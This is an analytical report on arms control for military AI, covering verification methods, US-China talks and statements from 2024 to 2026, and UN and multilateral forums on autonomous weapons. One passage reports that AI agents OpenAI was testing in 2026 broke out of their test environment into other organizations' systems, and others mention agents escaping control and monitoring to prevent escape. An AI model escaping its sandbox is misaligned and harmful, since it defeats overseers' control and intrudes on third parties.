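| Taps on the network between chips | Traffic that does not match declared work | Strongest versions need redesigned hardware | Baker and colleagues |
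| Power sensors and repeat runs | Computing that the owner has not accounted for | Small uses may hide in the margin of error | Baker and colleagues |
| Whistleblowers, interviews and spying | Any kind of violation | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are | Baker and colleagues |

Governments could start using whistleblowers and interviews fairly soon, but the technical checks on chips and networks will probably be possible to evade until researchers make substantial progress. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also describes secret data centers as the hardest problem, and warns that it will grow if AI can do the research itself. A secret project would then need fewer people and so have fewer potential whistleblowers.

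The same trade-off applies to data centers. Most belong to companies, which in Coe and Vaynman's theory should make them safer to inspect than military bases. But a data center may also serve an army, and it holds trained models that a spy could copy and use. Several proposals therefore try to reproduce the INF sensor, which let inspectors settle one question and revealed little else. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a device, so far only a schematic design, that would record the traffic between a data center and the outside world in a way both sides could trust.

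The United States and China could verify a limit on frontier AI by checking each other, since few other states have sites large enough to matter. Koopmanschap and Barten do not examine how the two would do this. Even perfect inspection of computing would reveal little about military use. Baker and colleagues note that small models, which their methods don't reliably cover, may be good enough for narrow military tasks.

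### Why governments wait

Many of these methods need years of work, which is a reason to start before the weapons are widespread, but governments rarely do. In *Controlling Tomorrow* (2019, revised May 2026), Canfil attributes this to secrecy. A state with a lead hides its work so that rivals can't copy it, but the rivals hide theirs too, so it can't see how close they are. By the time it finds out, the technology is usually in use or nearly so. Early limits appeal to a leading state only if it is unusually farsighted and suspects its advantage won't last. Canfil tests the argument on weather weapons and deep-sea launch systems, and on data about early agreements since 1850.

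Perry World House cites Canfil's 2026 article *The Opacity Trap* on a related obstacle, the wish to keep options open while a technology is new. It considers such obstacles real but often overstated, because armed forces adopt AI slowly. It adds that companies' standards and testing practices are partly public, so negotiators can refer to them more easily than to classified programs.

Slow adoption is a good answer to the fear that any agreement will soon be out of date. It does less to answer Canfil, since an army can adopt a technology slowly and in secret. Some of that secrecy is already gone in frontier AI, because China's best models can be downloaded and Washington can see that its lead in released models is a matter of months. By Canfil's reasoning, that should make early limits more attractive to Washington.

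The argument that militaries absorb new technology slowly is strongest for nuclear command, where they change systems cautiously, and weaker for drones, which both sides in Ukraine have adapted during the war. Shaw, Herzog and Potter argue in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (2026) that AI laboratories can alter global security faster than governments can write rules. For example, a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker on the day it is released, before any army has decided whether to adopt it.

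## What the United States and China have agreed on military AI

Washington and Beijing have held official talks on AI since May 2024, which is early by the standards of arms control, but the talks have produced little so far. The two governments' clearest written commitment on a military use of AI is one clause about nuclear weapons. In November 2026 an American official described a much broader promise, that humans will take part in all military decisions made with AI, but neither government has published it.

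### Geneva and the nuclear statement

At a summit in Woodside, California, in November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that government experts should discuss the risks of advanced AI. The experts met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (Watson, 2024) lists American delegates from the White House, the State Department and the Commerce Department, and Chinese delegates from the foreign ministry, the Communist Party's foreign affairs office and four bodies responsible for science, economic planning, the internet and industry.

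Watson called the discussion "candid and constructive", but Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch. The United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign policy officials, so the talks drifted into politics and trade. Scott Singer (2026), a China specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, gives a similar account in a May commentary and adds that the Chinese side mainly wanted Washington to lift its export controls. Most of the Chinese bodies on Watson's list deal with technology or the economy, so the mismatch was probably in who led the delegation and what they wanted rather than in which agencies came.

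Brookings also reports that the meeting focused on military applications. If so, the people best placed to discuss them were missing, because Watson's list includes no defense ministry from either country.

Six months later, on November 16, 2024, Biden and Xi met in Lima. According to the White House readout quoted by Lonergan, they agreed on "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". They also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, but this does not prohibit any specific system or use.

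The nuclear clause is a political statement by two leaders, not a treaty, and it has no definitions and no way to verify compliance. It covers the decision to use a weapon, but not the warning systems and analysis that would inform it. Under a literal reading, a president with three minutes to accept or reject a computer's recommendation would still be in control. Perry World House observes that governments have found it fairly easy to disavow machines that launch nuclear weapons, but have not formally committed to renouncing them.

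Even so, the clause is the most specific statement the two countries have made about military AI, and they made it when relations were poor. The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance* found hardly any further cooperation until Donald Trump went to Beijing eighteen months later, in May 2026.

### Beijing, May 2026

At the Beijing summit, the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. On May 14, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol" on AI, particularly to keep the most capable models away from non-state actors, according to Malay Mail (2026). Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that five days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, confirmed that the leaders had agreed on a dialogue between the two governments. Geopolitechs' *China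 Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* reports that the White House had still not formally announced the dialogue, although Trump and Bessent had more or less confirmed it in interviews.

The two sides described the purpose differently from the start. Bessent talked about security, while Guo talked about promoting the development of AI and improving its governance. Sun Chenghao, a scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, expected broader topics than in 2024, such as youth employment. Before the summit, analysts had named autonomous weapons as a worry both leaders shared, but neither Bessent nor Guo mentioned armed forces.

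### Washington, September 2026

On September 20, Bessent met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Bessent said they agreed on a formal dialogue with an emergency line for AI safety incidents, according to Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent hoped to reach a common view of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and non-state actors in cyberspace. China's Commerce Ministry called this the two countries' first dialogue on AI and said it was part of their eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The ministry's count leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, but it explains why the texts released a few days later refer to the "next" exchange.

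Xi met Trump at the White House on September 24. The White House issued a *Fact Sheet* (2026), and China issued its own list of outcomes a day later. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages of both. China also published a readout of the leaders' conversation, which Lonergan quotes.

| Subject | American fact sheet | Chinese texts |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
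| Purpose | Views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | Views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The same, for "AI incidents" |
| Misuse | Nothing in the AI passage | The two "can" jointly prevent "misuse and abuse" (readout) |
| Human control | Nothing in the AI passage | "AI must be kept under human control" (readout) |

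The first four lines match almost word for word, so officials probably negotiated them together. The main difference is the name for the technology, which the American list calls "super intelligence." This is the Trump administration's term for AI in general, which Trump adopted because he disliked the usual one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use it, but the Chinese list says "AI" throughout.

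Most specialists use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and an official who took the word in that sense might not report a fault in a drone's targeting software. Neither text defines an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that as late as November 17, the public statements left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert.

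The lines on misuse and human control come from China alone. The line on misuse says only that the two countries "can" act together, which commits neither of them to do so. The line on human control is firmer, but it is much more general than the 2024 clause because it applies to every kind of AI and does not specify what control requires.

None of these lines mentions weapons or armed forces. Separately from the AI dialogue, the governments agreed at the September summit to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), and Xi proposed a regular military dialogue, as Tan reports. If an autonomous Chinese vessel rammed an American one, commanders would need a military crisis channel more than one run by economic officials.

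### Shenzhen, November 2026

Bessent set out his aims for the next round in a speech on November 10. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he wanted to exchange testing methods and set up a direct channel for serious incidents. In his prepared remarks he added "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which brought the American position closer to the one China had published in September. That month, however, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

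Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. According to the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against the risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account presents this as Xi's own view, whereas it reports that both sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. It includes no statement by Trump about AI, or by anyone about military decisions.

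BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders agreed to establish minimum guardrails, but gives no details of them. It adds that Trump said he and Xi had discussed superintelligence but not its definition.

The next day Bessent went much further. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions and counted this among the main achievements of the trip. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story, gives his words. He described the agreement in three ways:

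- "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes"
- AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions"
- "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved"

These are three different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack on an air base and sends drones that pick their own targets when they arrive. The attack complies with the last version because a human launched the operation. It violates the first because the drones made military decisions with no human involved. Whether it complies with the middle version depends on whether one drone's strike is a "major" action. The first version would restrict weapons that both countries are developing, while the last would hardly restrict anything, since no army is known to let software start its operations.

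"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", which the leaders used about nuclear weapons in 2024, because a person who presses a button whenever a screen turns green is involved without controlling the decision.

*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks contains the agreement, and that neither side has explained how it would work. Bessent may well have reported a real exchange, since the Chinese account has Xi asking for human control of AI the day before, and it would have been natural for Trump to agree. But military planners cannot apply a spoken understanding that one side's finance minister has described in three ways. It is best treated as evidence of what the two leaders might be willing to sign.

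It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. In September, Bessent expected senior officials to discuss AI in Shenzhen, and in his November speech he said the leaders' meeting there would advance the dialogue. The published accounts of the summit describe a conversation between Trump and Xi but no session of the dialogue. On November 24, five days after the summit, Gilad Abiri's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published in Caixin, still described the next round as set for that month. The two governments could count the leaders' conversation as the exchange, since the September texts do not specify who must attend. Either way, they have not published a protocol, a list of reportable incidents or a date by which the channel will open.

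### Confidence-building measures, with two exceptions

Lonergan's judgment that the dialogue and the channel are confidence-building measures, not arms control, fits the September texts well, since they restrict nothing. In her view, both governments face a trade-off because they are competing hard over AI but also fear what it could do in a crisis, above all a nuclear one. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins", and China warned of strategic miscalculation and escalating conflicts in a 2021 position paper on military AI. Measures that make accidents less likely without slowing either side are the obvious first thing to agree on.

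Lonergan also notes that China regards AI as a risk to the ruling party as well as to international security, which may affect what Beijing means by human control. An American official would probably think of a soldier supervising a weapon, while a Chinese official might also think of the state supervising what AI systems do and publish in China.

Her label fits less well with the 2024 clause and Bessent's account, which she could not have considered because she wrote two weeks before Shenzhen. Both are promises about how a state will use force. Under Brennan's wide definition, they would be arms control if they were binding. Neither has any verification, and it is hard to see how either could be verified, because an outsider watching a missile or a drone cannot tell whether a person approved its launch.

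The incident channel could still be useful. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and into the systems of other organizations, including Hugging Face. If they had broken into a Chinese bank, Beijing might have suspected the American government, and a quick message from Washington could have prevented that.

For this channel to work, the company has to tell its government promptly, the government has to be willing to admit the failure, and the other side has to believe the admission. The nuclear hotline of 1963 connected the people who commanded the weapons, but with AI, a private laboratory may be the first to know and may have legal and commercial reasons to say nothing until it understands what happened. Convincing the other side is harder still, because a government that had ordered the intrusion could send the same apology. The channel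 would be more useful if the message came with evidence the other side could check.

### Whether the two can go further

Singer (2026) thinks the United States and China can reach agreements in small steps. In his September 2026 *Foreign Policy* article, *The U.S. and China Don’t Need an AI Grand Bargain*, he complained that the American debate was stuck between people who want full treaties and people who see no point in talking until China is desperate. He proposes instead a series of narrow, separate agreements on preventing extreme risks, managing crises and developing verification tools, so the two countries could cooperate on one without settling the rest.

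Singer begins with technical exchanges. Neither country can yet test reliably whether a model is safe, and Singer considers China further behind in this. Both hesitate to share what they know because they might reveal something useful to a rival, the same trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in weapons inspections. Singer would therefore limit what the experts discuss. They could talk about how to test more models for more kinds of danger, how to monitor a model so that it does not escape its test environment, and how to decide who gets access to a dangerous one. They would not share the techniques that make a model misbehave or the details of how they built it.

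This proposal is practical and suits the current state of the talks. In a related argument, Carnegie Endowment (2026) argues that whether each country improves its AI safety matters far more than whether the two do the same things. No one has to verify an improvement that a country makes for its own benefit.

Singer also expects small agreements to build the trust needed for larger ones. The record since 2023 gives this only limited support. The Woodside summit led to the Geneva talks, which may have helped produce the nuclear clause. Progress then stopped for a year and a half, and the talks resumed under a different US president with a different department in charge. In 2026 the two sides again agreed to exchange views, much as they had in 2023.

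In the May commentary, Singer also argued that Washington should refuse any exchange of "chips for safety", in which it would ease export controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. Refusing is reasonable if the chips would strengthen Chinese forces more than the commitments would restrain them. But chips seem to be what China wants most, and without them every small agreement has to appeal to Beijing on its own merits. That probably rules out any agreement that requires major concessions from China.

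Advocates of binding treaties think this is too slow. One of the most detailed proposals, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition that capped the size of training runs, prohibited some kinds of research and tracked AI chips to check compliance. Advocates argue that dialogue leaves both countries free to build the systems they fear, and that models may advance faster than talks about how to test them. Both countries would also have to agree on a treaty's definitions, which would reveal the differences among Bessent's three versions before a crisis occurred.

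Singer objects that the two countries do not yet agree on what the most serious risks are, let alone how to manage them. The proposal itself concedes that the political will is lacking. Its limits would also affect the leader and the follower unequally, and concern about relative gains is strongest in such cases. Even a binding treaty does not guarantee compliance, as Russia showed when it suspended New START. The treaty advocates explain what would be needed to stop a dangerous race more convincingly than they explain how to get both governments to sign.

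Sceptics of Beijing's motives can point to Geneva, where by Singer's account the Chinese delegation came to discuss export controls. They can also point to July 2024, when China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American arms sales to Taiwan. The present dialogue grew out of trade consultations, which makes it easy to tie AI safety to tariffs and chips. In Shenzhen, Xi asked Trump for cooperation on AI and warned him over Taiwan in the same conversation. In AEI's *A Summit that Distracted from Global Conflict’s Future* (2026), Hal Brands dismisses the summit as a distraction from unrelenting competition among the great powers.

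Some evidence suggests that Beijing was not using the talks only as leverage. Washington tightened its chip restrictions in the week of the Shenzhen summit, including the rules on chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Xi still met Trump and repeated his appeal on AI. A government that wanted only leverage would have had a good excuse to call off the talks. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over chips and export controls remained unresolved. The evidence would be stronger if it were clear that officials had also held their separate AI round.

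Chinese interest in the subject also goes beyond trade negotiators. *China US launch AI dialogue* cites Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, who called in February 2026 for cooperation on catastrophic risks, and Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wanted official talks to resume. Neither speaks for the government. The suspicion is also mutual. A week before Shenzhen, a *China Daily* editorial (2026) accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting exports of advanced technology to China.

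Talks can be worth holding even when the other side has different motives. Former American officials quoted by Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, argue that talks give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument is a good answer to American sceptics, but it makes talks less appealing to Beijing, which already suspects that openness helps the stronger side. If both delegations come mainly to learn about the other, each will reveal as little as it can.

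Singer's approach seems the most likely to produce results in the near term. The easiest next step would be for both governments to publish the same written version of what Bessent described. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026.

### What a two-state agreement would leave out

Much of the danger from military AI would remain outside the control of the United States and China even if they published a joint rule that a human must approve every strike, the channel worked, and their experts met every few months.

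The rule would not bind Russia or any of the other nuclear states. Perry World House describes a world of three nuclear "peers" and doubts that the methods of the superpower era can be adapted to it. The last serious fighting between nuclear powers was in May 2025, when India and Pakistan clashed and Indian aircraft struck deep inside Pakistani territory. A promise between Washington and Beijing would not have affected how much the Indian or Pakistani military relied on software. The rule would also not cover the dozens of other states that fly drones with some autonomy.

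The two governments would also struggle to keep capable models from non-state actors, the aim Bessent announced in May. If an armed group modified a downloaded Chinese model and used it to attack a port, the two governments might not know in time to send a warning. They could agree to hold back future releases, but they cannot recall models people have already copied.

The way each country's armed forces work also limits what an agreement can achieve. Perry World House stresses that the effects of military AI depend more on organizations, their training and their routines than on any one model. A rule about who approves a strike does not determine how many strikes an officer is asked to approve in an hour, or what the software leaves out of the summary the officer reads.

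## What the UN and wider groups of states have agreed on military AI

Diplomats began discussing autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva in 2014, ten years before American and Chinese officials first met there to talk about AI. The United States, China and Russia have taken part from the start, along with many states that a bilateral deal would leave out. Five forums now deal with military AI, at least in part. They differ mainly in who may join and in what happens when a strong state objects.

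| Forum | Who may join | How it decides | Latest result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert group on autonomous weapons | The 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons | Consensus | A mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028 |
| UN General Assembly | All 193 UN members | Majority vote | Yearly resolutions, which bind nobody |
| REAIM summits | Governments that the hosts invite | Each government signs or declines | A declaration with 35 signatories, February 2026 |
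| Political Declaration on military AI | Any government willing to endorse it | Each government signs or declines | 58 endorsing states by late 2024 |
| Paris Call | Governments and companies | Each signs or declines | Six countries and ten companies, November 2026 |

### The expert group in Geneva

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike soldiers and civilians alike. The parties have added five protocols to this framework so far, each on one kind of weapon. One from 1995 banned lasers designed to blind people, before any army had used them widely. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons want a sixth protocol to cover those weapons.

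In 2016 the parties set up a Group of Governmental Experts to study these weapons. Its 2023 mandate, quoted by the United Nations (2025), told the experts to "consider and formulate" what an instrument might contain. They had to agree by consensus, and the mandate left open what kind of instrument it would be. The group adopted its final report on September 4, 2026, its chair later told delegates in a meeting transcribed by the United Nations. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on a text defining such weapons. This was some progress, since governments had argued for years over words such as "select" and "lethal", but campaigners immediately accused the leading countries of stalling.

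The report went to the convention's review conference in November 2026, which had to decide what the group would do next. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating binding rules. Halfway through the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported this (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) describes the 98 more cautiously, as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

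The two camps disagreed about whether existing laws of war are enough. Most governments at the conference said the drafters of those laws did not have automated targeting in mind. Russia said the laws already cover it, and the United States preferred voluntary norms to treaty prohibitions. The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a Reuters story, also names Israel among the opponents. None of these accounts names China.

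What happened to the proposal over the week shows how the consensus rule works in practice. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the successive drafts:

- At the start of the week, most states backed a plan to "negotiate" a legally binding protocol by 2028. About a dozen wanted it within a year.
- By Thursday evening, every operative part was in square brackets, which mark disputed wording. "Consider and formulate" had appeared as an alternative to "negotiate".
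- On Friday afternoon, a new draft proposed a "framework protocol" that would mostly restate existing law. Hardly anyone seemed to know what a framework protocol was.
- During the night, this became a protocol, then an instrument with a "presumption" that it would be a protocol, then an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements".
- At about two in the morning, the text was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions".
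- By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, so the tone is hardly neutral, but other reports agree about the outcome. Løvold's headline blames both Russia and the United States, but the last objections in the account are all Russian. Delegates said in the corridors that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions allowing any negotiations. It is therefore unclear whether the United States alone would have blocked the two o'clock text.

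The result is weak, but slightly stronger than the group's previous mandate. The experts, who were previously asked to list elements of an instrument, will now write the instrument itself. The parties will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward". In a statement published as the conference was ending, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, regretted the lack of a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026). The two judgments are compatible, since Thöni was comparing the result with the previous mandate and the Red Cross with the one most states wanted.

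### What consensus and majority voting each produce

Consensus means that a text passes only if no party objects. The Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) notes that any single country can stop an agreement. The convention applies this rule to procedure as well as treaties, and Russia used it to block the review conference's agenda on the first day, before substantive talks began.

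The number of parties alone makes consensus difficult. If each of 128 parties had an independent 1 percent chance of objecting to a text, it would pass only 28 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent if there were two parties. In reality, objections come from the governments with the most to lose rather than at random, and those governments have a strong position because everyone else must make concessions to win their consent.

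Suppose five states would accept limits of up to 1, 3, 7, 8 and 9 respectively on a ten-point scale of strength. Under consensus, the limit can be no stronger than 1, because the first state would block anything more. Under simple majority voting, the five can adopt a limit of 7, which three of them would accept.

But suppose that the two reluctant states ignore the rule. If they own half the weapons, a limit of 7 on the other half averages 3.5 across all weapons, still well above the consensus limit of 1. The majority's rule does worse than the consensus only if the two states own more than six-sevenths of the weapons, or about 86 percent. This measure is crude because it assumes that the three willing states will keep to the limit while the others arm. They may well abandon it, for the reasons that make free-riding a problem in any large group.

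The United States and Russia together own 83 percent of the world's usable nuclear warheads. No state or pair of states is known to have a similar share of the world's autonomous drones. By this reasoning, governments that want rules have more to gain from going ahead without the strongest opponents when the rules cover drones than when they cover nuclear command.

The best defense of consensus is that the resulting rule includes the states that have to obey it. Russia made a version of this argument in a 2024 working paper cited by JURIST, maintaining that the experts must balance humanitarian concerns with states' defense interests within the consensus framework. The argument would be more persuasive if Russia had proposed a text that it could accept as binding.

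### Votes in the General Assembly

In the General Assembly, no state has a veto. A resolution on disarmament goes first to the First Committee, on which all members sit, and then to the full Assembly. Support in the committee for the yearly resolution on autonomous weapons has hardly moved:

- In 2023, the vote was 164 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the United Nations.
- In 2024, it was 161 to 3, with 13 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024).
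- In 2025, it was 156 to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025).
- In 2026, 163 states voted in favor, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The texts have passed by large majorities over four years, but their main opponents have not changed position. Few supporters have dropped out, although the United States, which did not oppose the first text, voted against the third.

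The Assembly has used these votes cautiously. In 2023 it asked the secretary-general to collect governments' views in a report. In 2024 it set up talks in New York for all states, including those outside the convention. In 2025 it called on the convention's parties to finish the elements of an instrument "with a view to future negotiations". This sent the work back to the convention, where Russia cannot be outvoted as it can in the Assembly. The sponsors probably wanted to keep the military powers in the talks, but the drawback of this approach became clear at the review conference a year later.

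The resolution's sponsors are mostly small or middle-sized states. The United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), that year's draft, lists 21 sponsors, none of which leads in military AI. They include six of the seven states that later proposed negotiations in Geneva.

On December 1, 2025, the full UN General Assembly voted on three texts about AI and weapons. The resolution on autonomous weapons passed by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, and one on AI in the military domain passed by 167 to 5, with 5 abstentions (United Nations, *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*, 2025). The military-domain resolution covers much more than weapons that choose their own targets. Its practical effect was modest, an informal exchange of views in Geneva in 2026, which was to last three days according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia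 Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

The third text was new and much more divisive. In it, the Assembly demanded that "human control and oversight" be kept over the command, control and communications systems of nuclear weapons, including those that use AI. It passed by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, France, the United Kingdom, Israel and North Korea. Together, these six own about 90 percent of the world's usable warheads.

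Only a year earlier, in Lima, the United States had agreed with China on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It most likely voted against the resolution because the Assembly's demand was wider and also covered warning and communications systems, where armed forces may want more automation. The demand was also framed as a step pending the total elimination of nuclear weapons, language that some nuclear states dislike. The vote of 118 to 9 is of little use here because the nine include most of the states whose conduct the resolution was meant to govern.

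### Summits and declarations

The hosts of the REAIM summits draft a text and each government decides whether to endorse it, so there is no vote and no state has a veto. At the first summit, in The Hague in 2023, about 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a general "call to action" on responsible use. At the second, in Seoul in 2024, about the same number endorsed a more detailed "blueprint", but China declined. The hosts did not invite Russia to either summit, and India attended both without endorsing either text.

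The Seoul blueprint called for keeping human control over actions critical to decisions on nuclear weapons. China rejected the document in September but agreed to a narrower nuclear clause with Joe Biden in November. China may have found it easier to make this commitment with one rival than as part of a broader text written by sixty governments. But it may also have rejected the blueprint because of one of its many other provisions.

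In A Coruña in February 2026, 35 of the 85 governments present signed, but not the United States or China. The total had not fallen when China refused to sign in Seoul, but it fell by almost half when the United States refused too. One summit is limited evidence, and the texts differed, but the fall is consistent with the Council on Foreign Relations' view that other governments hesitate to sign what the great powers might oppose. It also suggests that the American signature matters more to many of them than China's.

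The United States presented its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in The Hague in 2023, and 58 states had endorsed it by late 2024. These states undertake to review the legality of new systems, test the systems throughout their life, train the people who use them, and be able to switch the systems off if they behave unexpectedly. China, Russia and India have not joined. The first version also included a commitment to human control over nuclear decisions, but the version that states endorsed in November 2023 did not.

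Many governments could accept these practices because a careful army would want them anyway. The declaration does not say which weapons are unacceptable, and nobody checks whether its members keep their promises.

It also makes the later American position harder to explain. At the 2026 review conference, the United States argued for voluntary norms instead of a treaty, which is consistent with its having written some itself. But it had just refused a set of voluntary norms in A Coruña. A preference for non-binding rules can't explain both decisions, so the change of administration in Washington is probably part of the reason.

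The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dated November 9, 2026, is about AI in general. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), they promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

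The Paris Call is relevant to military AI mainly because of its membership. The US-China incident channel depends on private laboratories to report accidents promptly, and the Paris Call brings some of them into the same arrangement as governments. But without both the United States and China as members, it can't be used to pass warnings between the two states most likely to misread an incident.

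### How six states voted and signed

The votes in the table are from UN records, and the 2023 vote is the committee vote. The UN's summaries list only the states that voted against a text or abstained, so "no objection" means a state voted in favor or did not vote. For the nuclear text, the summary lists only the states that voted against, so a state marked "not against" may have voted in favor, abstained or not voted. Turkey's vote for the military AI text is in the committee's record, the United Nations' *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025).

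| | United States | China | Russia | India | Israel | Turkey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | No objection | Abstained | Against | Against | Abstained | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | Against | Abstained | Against | No objection | Against | Abstained |
| Military AI, 2025 | Against | No objection | Against | No objection | Against | In favor |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | Against | Not against | Against | Not against | Against | Not against |
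| Political Declaration | Endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Not endorsed | Endorsed | Endorsed |

The United States and China were on the same side in only three of the nine cases. Both signed at the 2023 REAIM summit, neither signed at the 2026 summit, and both stayed out of the Paris Call. They took different positions in all four votes and on the Political Declaration.

In 2025 the United States voted with Russia and Israel on all three texts. China was less hostile to each. On autonomous weapons, China abstained and the United States voted against, but the difference matters little because neither supported the text. Abstaining also fits China's policy. Since 2018 China has said it favors banning the use of fully autonomous weapons, but it defines them so narrowly that the ban might cover very little. For example, a weapon counts as fully autonomous only if nobody could stop it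 once it had started.

These positions don't follow the usual alliances. The United States split from most of its European allies on autonomous weapons, and France and Britain sided with it only on nuclear command. Turkey, a NATO member and a large exporter of drones, abstained twice on autonomous weapons but supported the broader text on military AI. A state's weapons programs seem to predict its vote better than its alliances do. India fits this pattern less well, because it opposed the 2023 text but had dropped its objection by 2025.

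Other states have passed resolutions despite American opposition and issued a summit declaration that neither the United States nor China signed. But none of these texts requires any state to give up a weapon. Five of the six states in the table did not support the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons. Three of those five, the United States, China and Russia, account for at least half of the world's military spending.

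A deal between Washington and Beijing would probably not settle the matter. On the last night in Geneva the obstacle was Russia, which fails several of the tests Lind uses to identify a great power. Russia could have blocked negotiations by objecting, even if the United States and China had jointly asked for them.

### Guterres's deadlines

António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has pressed for rules longer and more publicly than any head of government. In 2023 he asked states to agree by 2026 on a binding treaty against autonomous weapons that operate without human control. The Associated Press describes 2026 in one place as the deadline for a binding deal and in another as the deadline for starting negotiations, and states did neither in time.

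In a video message to the review conference, Guterres again asked for a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions", as Deen (2026) reports in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*. Wording similar to "prohibitions and restrictions" had been dropped from the draft at 3:30 on the final morning. On November 23, two days after the conference closed, he asked for a broader, global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). He leaves office at the end of December, so a successor will have to pursue it.

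Under a consensus rule, deadlines may even help the governments that oppose an agreement. If the talks fail, the law stays as it is, so only the governments that want new rules are under pressure to compromise before the deadline. In Geneva, the pro-treaty majority made most of its concessions in the last few hours, while Russia could wait. The new deadline of 2028 gives the same advantage to whichever government is least willing to agree.

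### The case for wide forums and the case against

Supporters of wide forums usually argue first that such forums are more legitimate. In the 2025 resolution on autonomous weapons, the General Assembly called for a "comprehensive and inclusive multilateral approach" that covers legal, ethical and humanitarian questions as well as security. Most states will never build an advanced autonomous weapon, but some may see one used on their territory. They have a fair claim to a say in the rules, and governments are more likely to respect rules they helped to write.

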